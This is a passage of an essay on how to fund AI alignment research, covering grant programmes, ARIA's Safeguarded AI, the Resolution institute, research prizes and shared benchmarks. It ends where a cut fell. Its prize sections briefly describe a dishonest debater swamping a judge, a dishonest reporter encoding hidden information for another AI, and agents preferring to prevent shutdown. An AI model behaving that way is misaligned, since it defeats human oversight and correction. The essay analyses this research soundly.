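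The promise also covers only the choice among proposals. A fund that hopes for another donation may avoid upsetting the donor, even if nobody asks it to. People connected to the companies also advise the programme. Its advisory board includes a Google DeepMind researcher and Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who had joined OpenAI's board by early 2025, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The Institute tests these companies' models and needs their cooperation to do so. The conflict would be worse if the money went to the Institute's own testers, but it goes to outside researchers.

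Google DeepMind seems to have more formal influence over the multi-agent call. The funders consider applications together, and whichever funder pays for a project can attach its own conditions. But Schmidt Sciences runs the process and normally lets researchers keep ownership of any inventions.

So far this looks like a limited problem, because most of the Alignment Project's questions are theoretical and few of the answers could hurt a company's sales. The risk is greater for subjects such as emotional dependence on chatbots, where a result could cost a donor money. For those subjects, a public funder should either do without company money or collect several years of it in advance, so that no company can stop paying after a result it dislikes.

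### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme started with a more ambitious goal than the other programmes. It aimed to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees of the kind people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation. Its first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer usually known as davidad.

In outline, the method begins with people writing a mathematical model of the system the AI will act on, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what counts as safe. The AI then proposes a plan for running the system and a certificate, which is a mathematical object showing that the plan meets the safety requirement. A small program that people trust checks the certificate, and the plan runs only if the certificate passes.

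One kind of certificate is a function $V$ that gives every state of the system a danger score of zero or more. Suppose that every unsafe state scores at least 1, and that from any state the expected score at the next step is no higher than the present one. If the system starts in state $x_0$, then

$$P(\text{the system ever becomes unsafe}) \le V(x_0).$$

A grid that starts with a score of 0.001 has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever becoming unsafe. Finding a suitable $V$ can require an enormous search, but checking the two conditions is much easier. The AI doing the search doesn't need to be trustworthy, since a false certificate fails the check.

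But the guarantee applies to the model, and the real grid may differ from it. If nobody modelled floods, the certificate gives no protection from them. People can also write the wrong safety requirement. These limits are serious for alignment, where much of the difficulty is saying exactly what an AI system should and shouldn't do.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, describes a small-scale precedent. In a DARPA project, software with proofs of correctness withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Writing the proofs scaled poorly to larger systems, so ARIA wants AI to write them.

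ARIA originally divided the work into three parts. Theorists and programmers would build the mathematical tools, a single nonprofit would receive £18 million to develop AI that could use them, and other teams would try the results in places such as power grids and supply chains. By November 2025 ARIA had cancelled the second part, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary commercial models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was meant to work on. He had thought he would probably select none of the applicants.

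ARIA put the £18 million into a larger effort on tools instead. It also dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems and moved to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

ARIA's forecast about AI looks right. By autumn 2026, general-purpose systems were producing computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures. An £18 million nonprofit that started in 2026 to train a specialised proof-writing system would probably have been out of date within months. This is a good example of a neglected problem that a funder should leave alone because it will soon become easy. Few grant programmes could have acted on such a forecast so quickly. ARIA could because it gives its directors discretion like that of DARPA's managers.

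The programme now has less to do with alignment than it did. A firewall with a proof of correctness protects a water company from attacks by an AI system, whatever the system's goals. That is valuable, but it doesn't make any AI system pursue what its developers intended. Ammann's second reason for the change is that governments have become less likely to agree that powerful AI should operate only behind such checks. A technical programme whose benefit depends on an international agreement can lose much of its purpose even if the research succeeds.

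Safeguarded AI drew on people with useful skills, but many of them had not moved far from their earlier research. Alessandro Abate of Oxford and Mirco Giacobbe of Birmingham, who lead two of the theory projects, had already published together in 2021 on using neural networks to find certificates. Myers's results would predict this for a standard call. The grants may still be useful, since they may be leading the two to do more of this work or apply it to harder systems.

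The programme has produced some results. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead funded projects, published a paper in April 2026 on how to build certificates for large systems from certificates for their parts. Another team, from the startup HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply chains and built a library of models, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The main product, an open-source toolkit, is still in development, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA's planners are still working out who will maintain the toolkit after that.

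By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least seven of the theory projects as closed and at least 11 as active. The closed projects include Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory for AI safety, one of the closest to alignment. "Closed" may only mean that a contract ended as planned. But Kosoy's subject has very few other funders, whereas researchers who verify software can return to an established field.

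### Resolution

Irving and his colleagues took a different approach when they left the government. In June 2026, they and Timaeus, a small group that uses geometry to study how networks learn, started a single large nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution. Its founders also include the mathematician Daniel Murfet, who had given up a tenured post to lead Timaeus's research.

Before anyone trains an AI system more capable than people, Resolution wants reasons to expect that the system will be safe. Its founders think that AI companies mostly fix failures as they find them, and that such fixes may stop working once people can no longer judge a system's output. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies do hardly any theory.

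Research on debate shows why theory might help. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which two people argued about a physics problem before a judge who didn't know the answer. One winning strategy for the dishonest debater was to make an argument so long and complicated that neither side could find the mistake. The honest debater could say that something was wrong but not where, so the judge had no good reason to agree. Irving expects that any method in which AI systems help supervise one another could fail this way. Today's models can't sustain a long enough debate to test this properly, because their accuracy falls after a few exchanges. But a theorist can define a simplified version of debate and try to prove which rules avoid the problem.

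Resolution is also betting that AI can do much of this work, since proofs are easy to check. The founders admit that models are worse than the best researchers at choosing what to prove, and they are not confident that automation will work in time.

Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far. Of this, $108 million is guaranteed, and Resolution gets the other $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing power. Coefficient is the only funder for now. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

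Much of the money will go on salaries. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advertisement from September 2026, offers $236,000 to $930,000 a year in Berkeley, depending on seniority. Resolution had planned for 40 to 80 staff within two years, but the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Operations Staff*, another advertisement, mentions growing to more than 60 in six months. If 60 people earned an average of $450,000, and benefits, taxes and offices added a quarter, staff would cost about $34 million a year. The guaranteed money would then last a little over three years, with nothing left for computing.

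High pay could be sensible if it attracts people from AI companies. Irving argues that an extra safety researcher does less good at a company than in a government or nonprofit, because the companies already have so many. High pay is harder to justify if it mainly attracts people from other independent groups. Resolution's founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and that they don't plan to train beginners.

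The effect depends mostly on how much more productive people become after they move. Suppose 40 of 60 staff leave other alignment jobs and nobody replaces them. If Resolution makes everyone 25% more productive, its staff do the work of 75 people, and the field gains the work of 35 people after subtracting the 40 who left. If automation makes everyone twice as productive, the gain is 80. The argument for the grant therefore depends largely on automation.

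### Mathematicians for a semester

Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute is a much cheaper way to recruit theorists. Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics, in July 2026, then took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop the most advanced models.

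The professors can try the subject without giving up their jobs, and a well-known director should help attract people who would ignore an ordinary call for proposals. If the first $10 million covers two groups of 30, the cost is about $167,000 per visitor, well under a third of the Alignment Project's average grant.

Visitors may not continue working on alignment after the semester ends. British researchers funded to work on a chosen topic tended to return to their earlier work when the grant ended, and a few months is a short time to change a career. Some visitors may also take jobs at the companies they got to know during the semester. That could still help alignment, but it wouldn't build the independent community that the institute's funder presumably wants. Small grants for visitors who leave with a good question, and perhaps for one doctoral student each, would make the semester's effects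 more likely to last.

### Many grants or one institute

At the Alignment Project's average of £450,000 per project, Resolution's $160 million would pay for about 265 projects. Whether that would be better depends on how much researchers gain from working together and how likely they are to all fail at once.

Resolution's founders think its research areas will each supply what the others lack. For example, work on how networks learn might show when to intervene in training, and work on debate might show what to teach the model at that point. Separate groups that exchange ideas every six months will do so only six times in three years, while people in the same building can do it every day. A two-person university team also can't afford engineers or the security that AI companies may demand before they give outsiders access to their newest models, but a large organisation can share those costs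 among its teams.

The drawback of bringing research areas together in one institute is that a single event can stop them all. Suppose a funder supports six areas in separate places, and each has an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^6$, or 47%. If bringing them together raises each area's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one success rises to 62%. But if there is also a one in four chance that the whole institute fails, because its leader leaves or its only funder loses interest, that figure falls back to 47%. These numbers are invented, but a one in four risk is plausible for a new organisation. The Alignment Project's second round didn't appear as planned after some of the people who ran the first one left.

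Resolution has tried to limit this risk by giving each research area a director, who will have considerable freedom over its direction, culture and hiring. But the directors all report to Irving and all the areas rely on automation, so their chances of success aren't independent. A funder with 60 separate grantees is less exposed to one person's mistaken view of the field, unless it chooses all 60 for the same reason.

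Resolution's advantage in speed is smaller than it first appears. The Alignment Project took seven months from launch to its first grants, compared with six weeks for Resolution's. The Institute's staff spent those months choosing people and improving their plans, and Resolution has to do much of the same work through hiring after the money has arrived.

The better design also depends on the subproblem. One institute makes sense where researchers share methods and need expensive engineering, as in automated theory. When nobody knows which discipline has the right tools, small grants to many disciplines are a cheaper way to find out. Multi-agent safety is still at that stage, so a single institute for it would probably commit too early to economics or computer security.

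The two designs can also support each other. Resolution intends to publish openly by default and has a small budget for grants to outsiders. A tenth of the $160 million would pay for about 26 grants to independent teams, at the Alignment Project's average grant size. Some of these grants should fund people to look for errors in Resolution's proofs and experiments, since an organisation that produces theory quickly with AI will need more checking than its own staff can do.

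## Prizes

A funder can offer an inducement prize for solving a problem and let anyone try, whereas a grant or an institute requires the funder to choose the researchers before they do the work. Retroactive prizes and honours such as medals both reward work already done, but the value of an honour is mostly recognition.

An inducement prize is announced before the research is done, so it may lead to work that would not otherwise have been done. A retroactive prize or an honour can't cause the research it rewards, because that research is already finished. It can still change what people do next, either because they hope to win a later award or because the publicity makes the topic more attractive.

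### When a prize beats a grant

A prize works best when the funder can recognise a solution but doesn't know who is likely to find it. Suppose a serious attempt at a problem takes three months and costs $40,000, mostly in pay. One of 50 interested researchers has an idea that would work, but the funder can't tell which one. With $250,000 the funder can make six grants, which gives a 12% chance of funding the right person. If that researcher knows the idea is good, though, a $250,000 prize will probably persuade them to attempt the problem.

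*Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory* justifies prizes in roughly this way, citing uncertainty and differences in what people know. Challenge Works (2026), which promotes prizes, also argues that naming a goal instead of a method lowers barriers to entry and attracts "unusual suspects".

The goal of a prize is often hard to state. *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) builds on earlier research on the difficulty of specifying every technical feature of a breakthrough in advance. A funder who offered a prize for a test that detects collusion between agents might have to pay for one that stops working on the next generation of models.

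Sometimes the goal is clear but everyone already knows who would have to act. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize for getting AI companies to inspect one another's security needs a few companies to cooperate, so direct negotiation might work about as well. The fund has made trying less risky, since according to Manifund, the fund will check a plan's eligibility in advance and consider grants towards prospective inspections.

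### What an entrant can expect

If 50 people enter for the $250,000 and are equally likely to win, each wins an average of $5,000, no matter how the funder divides the money. Three months of serious work costs $40,000, so an entrant who did it would lose $35,000 on average. An entrant who only wanted to break even would stop after about a week and a half.

To justify the full three months, an entrant would need a 16% chance of winning the whole sum, eight times the average. They would also need $40,000 to live on in the meantime. The prize is therefore likely to attract:

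- people who can write an entry in a few days
- people who have already done most of the work for another reason
- people who think, rightly or wrongly, that they are much more likely to win than the others
- people who mainly want recognition, a job or an excuse to learn the subject

A funder who wants a solution is hoping that someone in the third group is right. A funder building a research community should care more about the fourth group, and especially about what its members do after the contest.

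A prize can look like a bargain for the funder because the entrants, most of whom won't win, may together spend far more than it pays. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) reports that the 26 teams competing for a $10 million prize for private spaceflight spent more than $100 million between them. But some of that money surely went to several teams solving the same problems separately. The spaceflight teams could also hope to build a business afterwards, which teams working on a neglected alignment problem usually can't.

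### A century of farm machinery

The best quantitative evidence on inducement prizes comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Each year the Society announced which kinds of machine it would reward, then tested the entries at the following year's show. Brunt and colleagues matched 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939 with British patent records.

Doubling the prize money was associated with 7% more entrants, and each additional medal with 12% more. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same was associated with 23% more entrants, but raising their average value was not associated with an increase. If these results carry over to research, a funder who wants many people to try a problem should probably offer several modest prizes instead of one large one.

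Prizes can attract entries without producing inventions, and the Society may have offered them for machines that were improving quickly anyway. Brunt and colleagues address the second problem by looking at 1856 to 1872, when the Society rotated its prizes through three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule. Inventors' progress is unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle by chance. In that period, each additional medal was associated with about 8% more patents in the category, and about 18% more patents whose owners later paid a £50 renewal fee. Doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents. Over the whole century, neither medals nor money had a clear effect on patents, and some of the medal results weaken when the calculation also includes prize money.

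The prizes could have moved inventors from one kind of machine to another without increasing invention overall. In the working paper, Brunt and colleagues found no significant tendency for inventors to switch categories in response to a prize, and concluded that redirection couldn't explain the increase. In the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) are more cautious and say that redirection explains part of the increase. Some inventors may also have delayed a patent to fit the prize schedule, or taken one out because they were about to show their machine in public.

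Medals probably worked well because winners could use them to sell machines. The average cash prize covered only about a third of the price of one machine, but farmers trusted the Society's approval. It earned that trust with trials that cost about £2,000 a year by 1878. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for sheaf-binding machines because no entry worked well enough, then gave it to an improved machine a year later. A medal for alignment research would have to lead to something else, such as a job or a grant, because solutions to problems that companies neglect have few customers.

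Of the 705 people who entered the Society's contests between 1856 and 1872, 454 did so at least twice. But they already had a trade to return to between shows, so they didn't need the contests to stay in the field.

This study is more informative than the famous stories about prizes. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, points out that Louis Daguerre never had a French patent on photography and had lobbied the French government for support. Economists have cited the government's supposed purchase of his patent as evidence that buying out inventors works. Khan also considers the usual account of Britain's prize for measuring longitude misleading.

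### One large prize seen from inside

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) studies a single contest, the $10 million Progressive Automotive X Prize for a highly efficient vehicle. It divides the evaluation of a prize into objectives, design and performance. Design includes the technical specifications, incentives, qualifying rules and process for making awards. According to MIT News, the researchers interviewed competitors, organisers and sponsors, and watched the contest as it happened.

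The research also covered teams that dropped out, which accounts of prizes usually omit. *The incentives and disincentives of innovation prizes*, a thesis by Bhushan that Murray co-supervised, surveyed these teams. Organisers of alignment contests could run a similar survey at little expense. It would be useful because people who give up halfway often know more than the winner about what was wrong with the rules.

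A case study of a contest can show how people responded to its rules, but not what would have happened without the prize. *Innovation inducement prizes*, a review of the subject, calls this the fundamental problem in evaluating prizes. Challenge Works, an organisation that promotes prizes, wrote in 2026 that systematic evidence on whether they cause innovation was "still emerging", partly because prizes differ so much from one another.

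### Topics that grew after an honour

Honours are easier to study in bulk because there are so many of them. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) compiled data on 405 scientific prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 topics. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the ten years before the award.

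Their measure of extra growth is

$$\Delta_t = \log(Y_t) - \log(\tilde{Y}_t)$$

where $Y_t$ is the size of the honoured topic $t$ years after the prize and $\tilde{Y}_t$ is the average for its matched topics. Ten years after the prize, $\Delta$ for published papers was 0.335. Since $e^{0.335}$ is about 1.40, the honoured topics were producing 40% more papers. They also had 37% more new entrants, and almost half of those entrants were publishing for the first time. Scientists already in the topic stayed in larger numbers too.

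These results don't establish that the prize caused the growth, and Jin and colleagues describe their test as non-causal. A committee of experts may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before the growth shows up in ten years of publication counts. The winner may also have attracted students and collaborators who would have expanded the topic anyway. If some scientists left the comparison topics to join the honoured ones, the gap would overstate the gain to science as a whole.

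Research funding doesn't seem to explain the pattern. Among topics funded by the National Institutes of Health, honoured topics had no more funding than their matches before the prize, and their funding didn't rise afterwards. Growth was larger when the prize was specific to a discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. An annual award for the best recent paper on agents from different companies would meet all three conditions and might cost $50,000. It would be a reasonable gamble at that price, even if most of the correlation isn't causal.

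### DARPA's driverless vehicles

DARPA's races for driverless vehicles are the most encouraging precedent for using prizes to build a research community, which the IBM Center for The Business of Government describes as one of the races' aims. DARPA offered $1 million for the first race, held in the Mojave Desert in 2004, but no vehicle got further than about seven and a half miles. It doubled the prize and repeated the race in 2005, when five vehicles finished a 132-mile course and Stanford's came first. Carnegie Mellon won a third contest in 2007, held in a mock city with traffic.

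Several of the best-known entrants stayed in the field. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's driverless car project in 2009 and recruited from rival teams, including Chris Urmson of Carnegie Mellon. David Hall, who entered a vehicle and didn't win, developed a laser sensor that most finishers used in the 2007 race. The races had introduced these people to one another and shown outsiders which of them could make a car drive itself.

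These careers are remembered because they were successful, so they don't show what share of all entrants stayed in the field. The field also existed before the prizes. DARPA had funded research on autonomous vehicles since the 1980s, and Stanford and Carnegie Mellon already had strong robotics groups. Two years after the last race, a rich company offered the entrants jobs. Without those jobs, many might have gone back to other kinds of robotics.

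DARPA's contests had two advantages that a funder could copy more easily, though alignment contests have mostly had neither. Anybody could see whether a vehicle had finished, and a team that failed in 2004 could spend the next year fixing its vehicle for another attempt at nearly the same goal.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, ran a contest in early 2022 on getting a model to report the information in its internal calculations. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show. If a thief covers the camera with a picture of the diamond, the predicted video looks normal, but the AI's calculations may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. Developers would like to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions using those calculations.

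Two very different reporters can give the same answers on every example that people can check. One honestly translates the internal information, while the other works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that ordinary training gives the AI no reason to prefer the honest reporter.

Entrants to the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest had to propose a training method that would favour the honest reporter. The center's researchers then looked for a counterexample, a situation in which the method would fail. *Prizes for ELK proposals* promised $5,000 for any method that survived all the counterexamples already published, and up to $50,000 for a promising new idea. A method could therefore win a prize without solving the problem, as long as the researchers needed a new counterexample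 to defeat it.

One popular proposal was to reward the reporter for giving answers that help a second AI with some task. The researchers objected that a dishonest reporter could encode information for the second AI in its choice of words. They considered this objection easy, so proposals open to it received at most an honourable mention. Entrants who restricted the wording, or required the answers to be consistent with one another, won a prize because the researchers had to find a harder objection.

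Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals. The Center gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The entries were better than the researchers expected, and some contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries followed approaches the Center had already considered, and many resembled one another. The Center's next major paper, on formalising the presumption of independence, took a different direction from the main prize-winning approaches.

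Judged as a search for a solution, the contest paid a lot for mostly familiar ideas. But the organisers had said that a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and this seems to have worked for some. Sam Marks won $20,000 in the first round while a doctoral student in mathematics, and later led Anthropic's 2025 experiment in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Jacob Hilton, another winner, joined the Center.

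Other winners were not new to the field. They included Beth Barnes, who had run experiments on debate at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who sat on the Center's board and couldn't accept the money. The Center named the winners but didn't publish the other submissions, so only the Center could write to all the entrants to find out how many stayed in alignment.

### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Larger language models usually do better at almost everything. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, asked for important tasks on which larger models do worse. They hoped to find cases where ordinary training teaches behaviour that could become dangerous. Entries were easier to judge than the Center's, because the organisers could run each task on models of different sizes and plot the scores.

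The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $250,000: one prize of $100,000, five of $20,000 and ten of $5,000. The first round drew 43 submissions, and the two rounds together drew 99, according to *Inverse Scaling* (2023). The organisers awarded 11 prizes of $5,000 and none of the larger ones, because they found no robust problem that seemed likely to matter greatly in the long run. They paid out $55,000 of the $250,000.

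Models failed the winning tasks for fairly simple reasons. In one task, the question redefined a familiar mathematical symbol, and larger models were more likely to keep using its usual meaning. In another, "hindsight neglect", the task was to judge whether a bet had been worth taking. In all the worked examples, good bets had turned out well and bad bets badly, and larger models were more likely to answer based on the outcome alone. *Inverse Scaling* traces the failures to four sources, including memorised text and examples that are correct but misleading.

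Some of the trends soon reversed. Tests on a larger Google model found that scores on six of the 11 tasks fell with size at first and then rose. A comment on the Inverse Scaling Prize announcement quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-4 got almost 100% on hindsight neglect. Some early comparisons were unfair because they gave the larger model an extra worked example, which can make a task much easier. It is unclear whether GPT-4 improved because of its size or because OpenAI had trained it on similar questions. The commenter suggested keeping half of the winning tasks secret, which would have helped settle this.

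The judges tested the entries on several families of models, including some that entrants hadn't seen, but couldn't test models that didn't exist yet, so the reversals don't mean their choices were bad. A funder who wants problems that persist in newer models might hold back part of each prize and pay it only if the result still holds on models released over the following year.

The most lasting result was a public set of tasks that other researchers could use. The organisers' write-ups don't cover whether the winners kept working on alignment, and a $5,000 prize for one dataset gave the winners little reason to do so. An invitation to co-write the paper may have mattered more to a student than the money.

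### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards, which Open Philanthropy funded, opened in late 2022 and were the most direct attempt to recruit newcomers. One of the contest's two questions was how to keep a powerful AI system open to being shut down. The other concerned systems that learn a different goal from the one their developers intended. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000, asked for entries of about 500 words and said the contest was mainly for people without experience in alignment.

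Researchers criticised the format in the comments. Some expected established machine learning researchers to distrust a contest with large sums, subjective criteria and judges from a small circle with few publications at leading conferences. The organisers replied that they weren't mainly trying to attract established researchers, and that nobody had defined these problems precisely enough to score entries numerically. This defence is fair, but it implies that the problems didn't suit a prize very well. One specialist in the shutdown problem argued that mathematicians had mostly solved the technical part and that the real difficulty was persuading companies to use the solutions. Judges can't easily recognise progress on a problem if experts disagree about whether it is still open.

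The organisers received 118 submissions and awarded seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, along with honourable mentions of $1,000. The largest prize went to the philosopher Elliott Thornley for work on agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to influence whether anyone presses it, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proved two theorems showing that, under fairly weak conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it prefers to prevent or cause the shutdown. Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, even when one of the options gets slightly better.

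Another winning entry was a paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues on using language models to write tests for other models. It came with 154 datasets, so the prospect of a $6,000 prize can't have motivated much of the work. The organisers may still have been right to reward it, but the prize added little research that wouldn't have happened anyway.

Thornley said in the entry that the work would continue, and has since published more on the same proposal. Jan Betley, who received an honourable mention, later led the first study of models that learn bad behaviour in one narrow subject and then misbehave in many others. Thane Ruthenis, who won $11,000, had already won a prize in the contest on latent knowledge. These are good outcomes for small sums, though all three might have stayed in the field without the money. The organisers made their announcement too early to report what the other entrants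 did next.

### What the three contests paid for

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Paid out | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | about $1,400 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 prizes | $55,000 | about $560 |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7 prizes, 5 honourable mentions | about $66,000 | about $560 |

At a rate of $40,000 for three months, these averages would pay for one or two days of work per entry. Many entrants must have spent longer, so they presumably entered partly out of interest in the problem, for the attention or for the chance of a job. This fits the evidence on medals and suggests that organisers could have offered smaller prizes and spent the difference on whatever entrants wanted next. Ten grants of $15,000 to let the most promising entrants continue for about a month would have cost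 about half as much as the Center's prizes.

A funder could find out fairly cheaply whether such contests recruit people. The organisers have the email addresses behind more than 400 entries, and could ask what each person was working on before the contest and a few years later. Comparing the weakest winners with the strongest losers would be especially useful, because the two groups should be similar apart from the award. In the Swedish study of targeted calls, winners and rejected applicants moved towards the topic at the same rate. If that is also true here, the contest may be useful, but the size of the prizes probably doesn't matter.

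### The Corrigibility Research Fund

The Corrigibility Research Fund (2026) combines grants with retroactive prizes. Corrigibility includes an AI system shutting down when asked and pointing out its own flaws. Max Harms, who manages the fund, announced at least $200,000 for 2026, split roughly equally between grants and prizes.

Harms favors prizes because finished work is easier to judge than a proposal, researchers don't have to write an application, and the publicity draws attention to good ideas. Prizes may also buy more effort per dollar if many people work in the hope of winning. The fund will consider the same work more than once, possibly in later years. Harms has allocated some of the prize money to a critic of corrigibility. This is sensible because rewarding only supporters would produce less evidence about whether the idea works.

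The fund paid its first $27,000 in prizes in July 2026, too early to have influenced much of the research it rewarded. Later prizes could have more effect, but only if researchers believe that the fund will survive. Suppose someone planning a $40,000 project thinks there is a 50% chance that the fund will exist when they finish and, if it does, a 20% chance of winning a $20,000 prize. The expected value of the prize is then $2,000. Harms admits that the fund's long-term existence isn't guaranteed, so it will probably have to rely mainly on grants to recruit researchers.

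More than 100 people and groups applied for the Corrigibility Research Fund's first round of grants, asking for about $2.5 million. The fund gave $132,000 to eight projects, many of them by people new to the field. The recipients include a doctor, the founder of a robotics company, a mathematics undergraduate and an economist who specialises in decision theory. A grant of $20,000 or $35,000 gives such people a few months to find out whether they like the work, and a later prize can reward them if it goes well. This avoids the main weakness of an ordinary contest, where entrants must fund their own research.

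Selecting newcomers has become harder because language models make it easy to write a plausible application. In the Corrigibility Research Fund's *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications*, Harms describes counting obviously AI-written text against an applicant, while regretting that this will exclude some brilliant outsiders. An open essay contest would now have the same problem on a larger scale, because even a 1% chance of $5,000 is worth the few minutes it takes to produce an entry, and most of the work would fall to the judges. The problem is smaller for retroactive prizes, because nobody has to enter, and smallest for contests whose results a computer can check, though a funder might get such a result sooner by paying for AI labour.

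Harms thinks the effect on people's careers matters more than the projects themselves, but warns that those who change direction easily are "prone to wandering off later". The fund says it hopes that within a year several people will think of corrigibility as their subfield. Anyone will be able to look up what the recipients are doing in the summer of 2027, because there are only eight grants and a short list of prizes.

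## Benchmarks that start a field

Like DARPA's desert races, a benchmark gives researchers a clear result and another chance to improve on it, even when the problem has no defined endpoint.

### How a shared task works

The method usually has five parts:

1. Organisers describe a task exactly enough that every team is solving the same problem.
2. They give all the teams the same data.
3. They keep the answers to the final test secret, so that nobody can adjust a system to fit them.
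4. They score every entry with the same formula.
5. Everyone meets regularly to compare scores and explain what they did.

In speech recognition, the usual formula is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript, $S$ is how many the system got wrong, $D$ is how many it missed and $I$ is how many it invented. A system that gets six words wrong, misses three and adds one in a 100-word passage scores 10%.

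Shared data makes it much cheaper to enter the field. Suppose collecting good data costs $1 million and each team's own research costs $100,000. Ten teams would spend $11 million working separately, but only $2 million if they shared the data. An eleventh team could then join for $100,000, even if its members know nobody in the field.

### Speech recognition and text search

Speech researchers came to this method after losing their funders' trust. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs accused them of behaving like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". DARPA funded a speech programme in the 1970s, then stopped for about ten years. Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time.

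The tests were meant to guard against fraud. According to the summary of a 2011 conference talk (AAAS, 2011), they were very good at helping researchers communicate, and their most important effect may have been to lower barriers to entry. If two teams report error rates of 12% and 9% on the same recordings, the first team has a good reason to read the second team's paper.

DARPA's early speech recognition tests used people reading aloud, with vocabularies of 1,000 to 64,000 words, and later ones used ordinary telephone conversations. The best systems' error rate on these conversations fell from around 40% of words in the mid-1990s to about 6% by 2016. Faster computers and more data account for much of this improvement, so it can't all be credited to the tests.

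Text search is the better documented case. Around 1990 Wayne asked Donna Harman, a researcher at the US standards agency NIST, to build a collection for testing search systems. Researchers had been using collections of 12,000 documents at most, and companies doubted that the results would hold for real archives. Harman's collection had about 750,000. She persuaded DARPA to release it and to pay for a workshop, and 25 organisations took part in the first Text REtrieval Conference, or TREC, in 1992.

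A search test needs an answer key showing which documents are relevant to each question. With 750,000 documents and 50 questions, judging every document for every question would take more than 37 million decisions. TREC's judges, mostly retired intelligence analysts, instead read only the top results from the competing systems, and unread documents count as irrelevant. If 25 systems each supply 100 documents, the judges read at most 2,500 per question.

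This shortcut could be unfair to a new method that finds good documents no other system has found. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) describes a test that removed from the answer key the relevant documents only one system had found, then rescored that system. On one early collection, this changed a system's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. But the shortcut works less well as collections grow, and a 2005 collection was biased against systems that found less common types of document. An alignment benchmark with an answer key built from today's methods could penalise a better method in the same way.

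Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) estimated the economic benefit of TREC in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*. TREC cost $29 million between 1991 and 2009, or about $1.5 million a year. They estimated that each dollar spent produced $3.35 in benefits for the organisations that answered a survey, or $5.07 when they extrapolated to similar organisations.

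These figures come from a NIST-commissioned study that asked researchers to put a money value on TREC. Of the 93 Americans who answered, 77 had attended a workshop, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. The accounts also list a cost of only $61,000 for 1997, compared with more than $1.7 million in the years on either side. If records are missing, the return falls to roughly $3.10 to $4.70 per dollar spent, but the estimate also leaves out the benefits to people who only use search engines. TREC would still have paid for itself if the researchers had overstated its value threefold.

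The survey also has some evidence on recruitment. Of 61 academic respondents, 67% believed that TREC had led more people to take graduate degrees in the subject, and 84% thought that attending as a student improved a person's job prospects. Nobody compared these opinions with enrolment figures.

Participation in TREC peaked at 117 organisations in 2005 and had fallen to 56 by 2008. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving research on search but told Rowe and colleagues that it mattered less for web search from the early 2000s, when companies were working with far larger collections. TREC kept going by adding new tasks, such as searching video, legal records and genetics papers. In 2025 it had ten tasks and 73 groups from 23 countries. It still depends on its sponsor for the judging, and NIST warns in its *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) that it can't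 yet predict what it will be able to pay for.

### Protein structures

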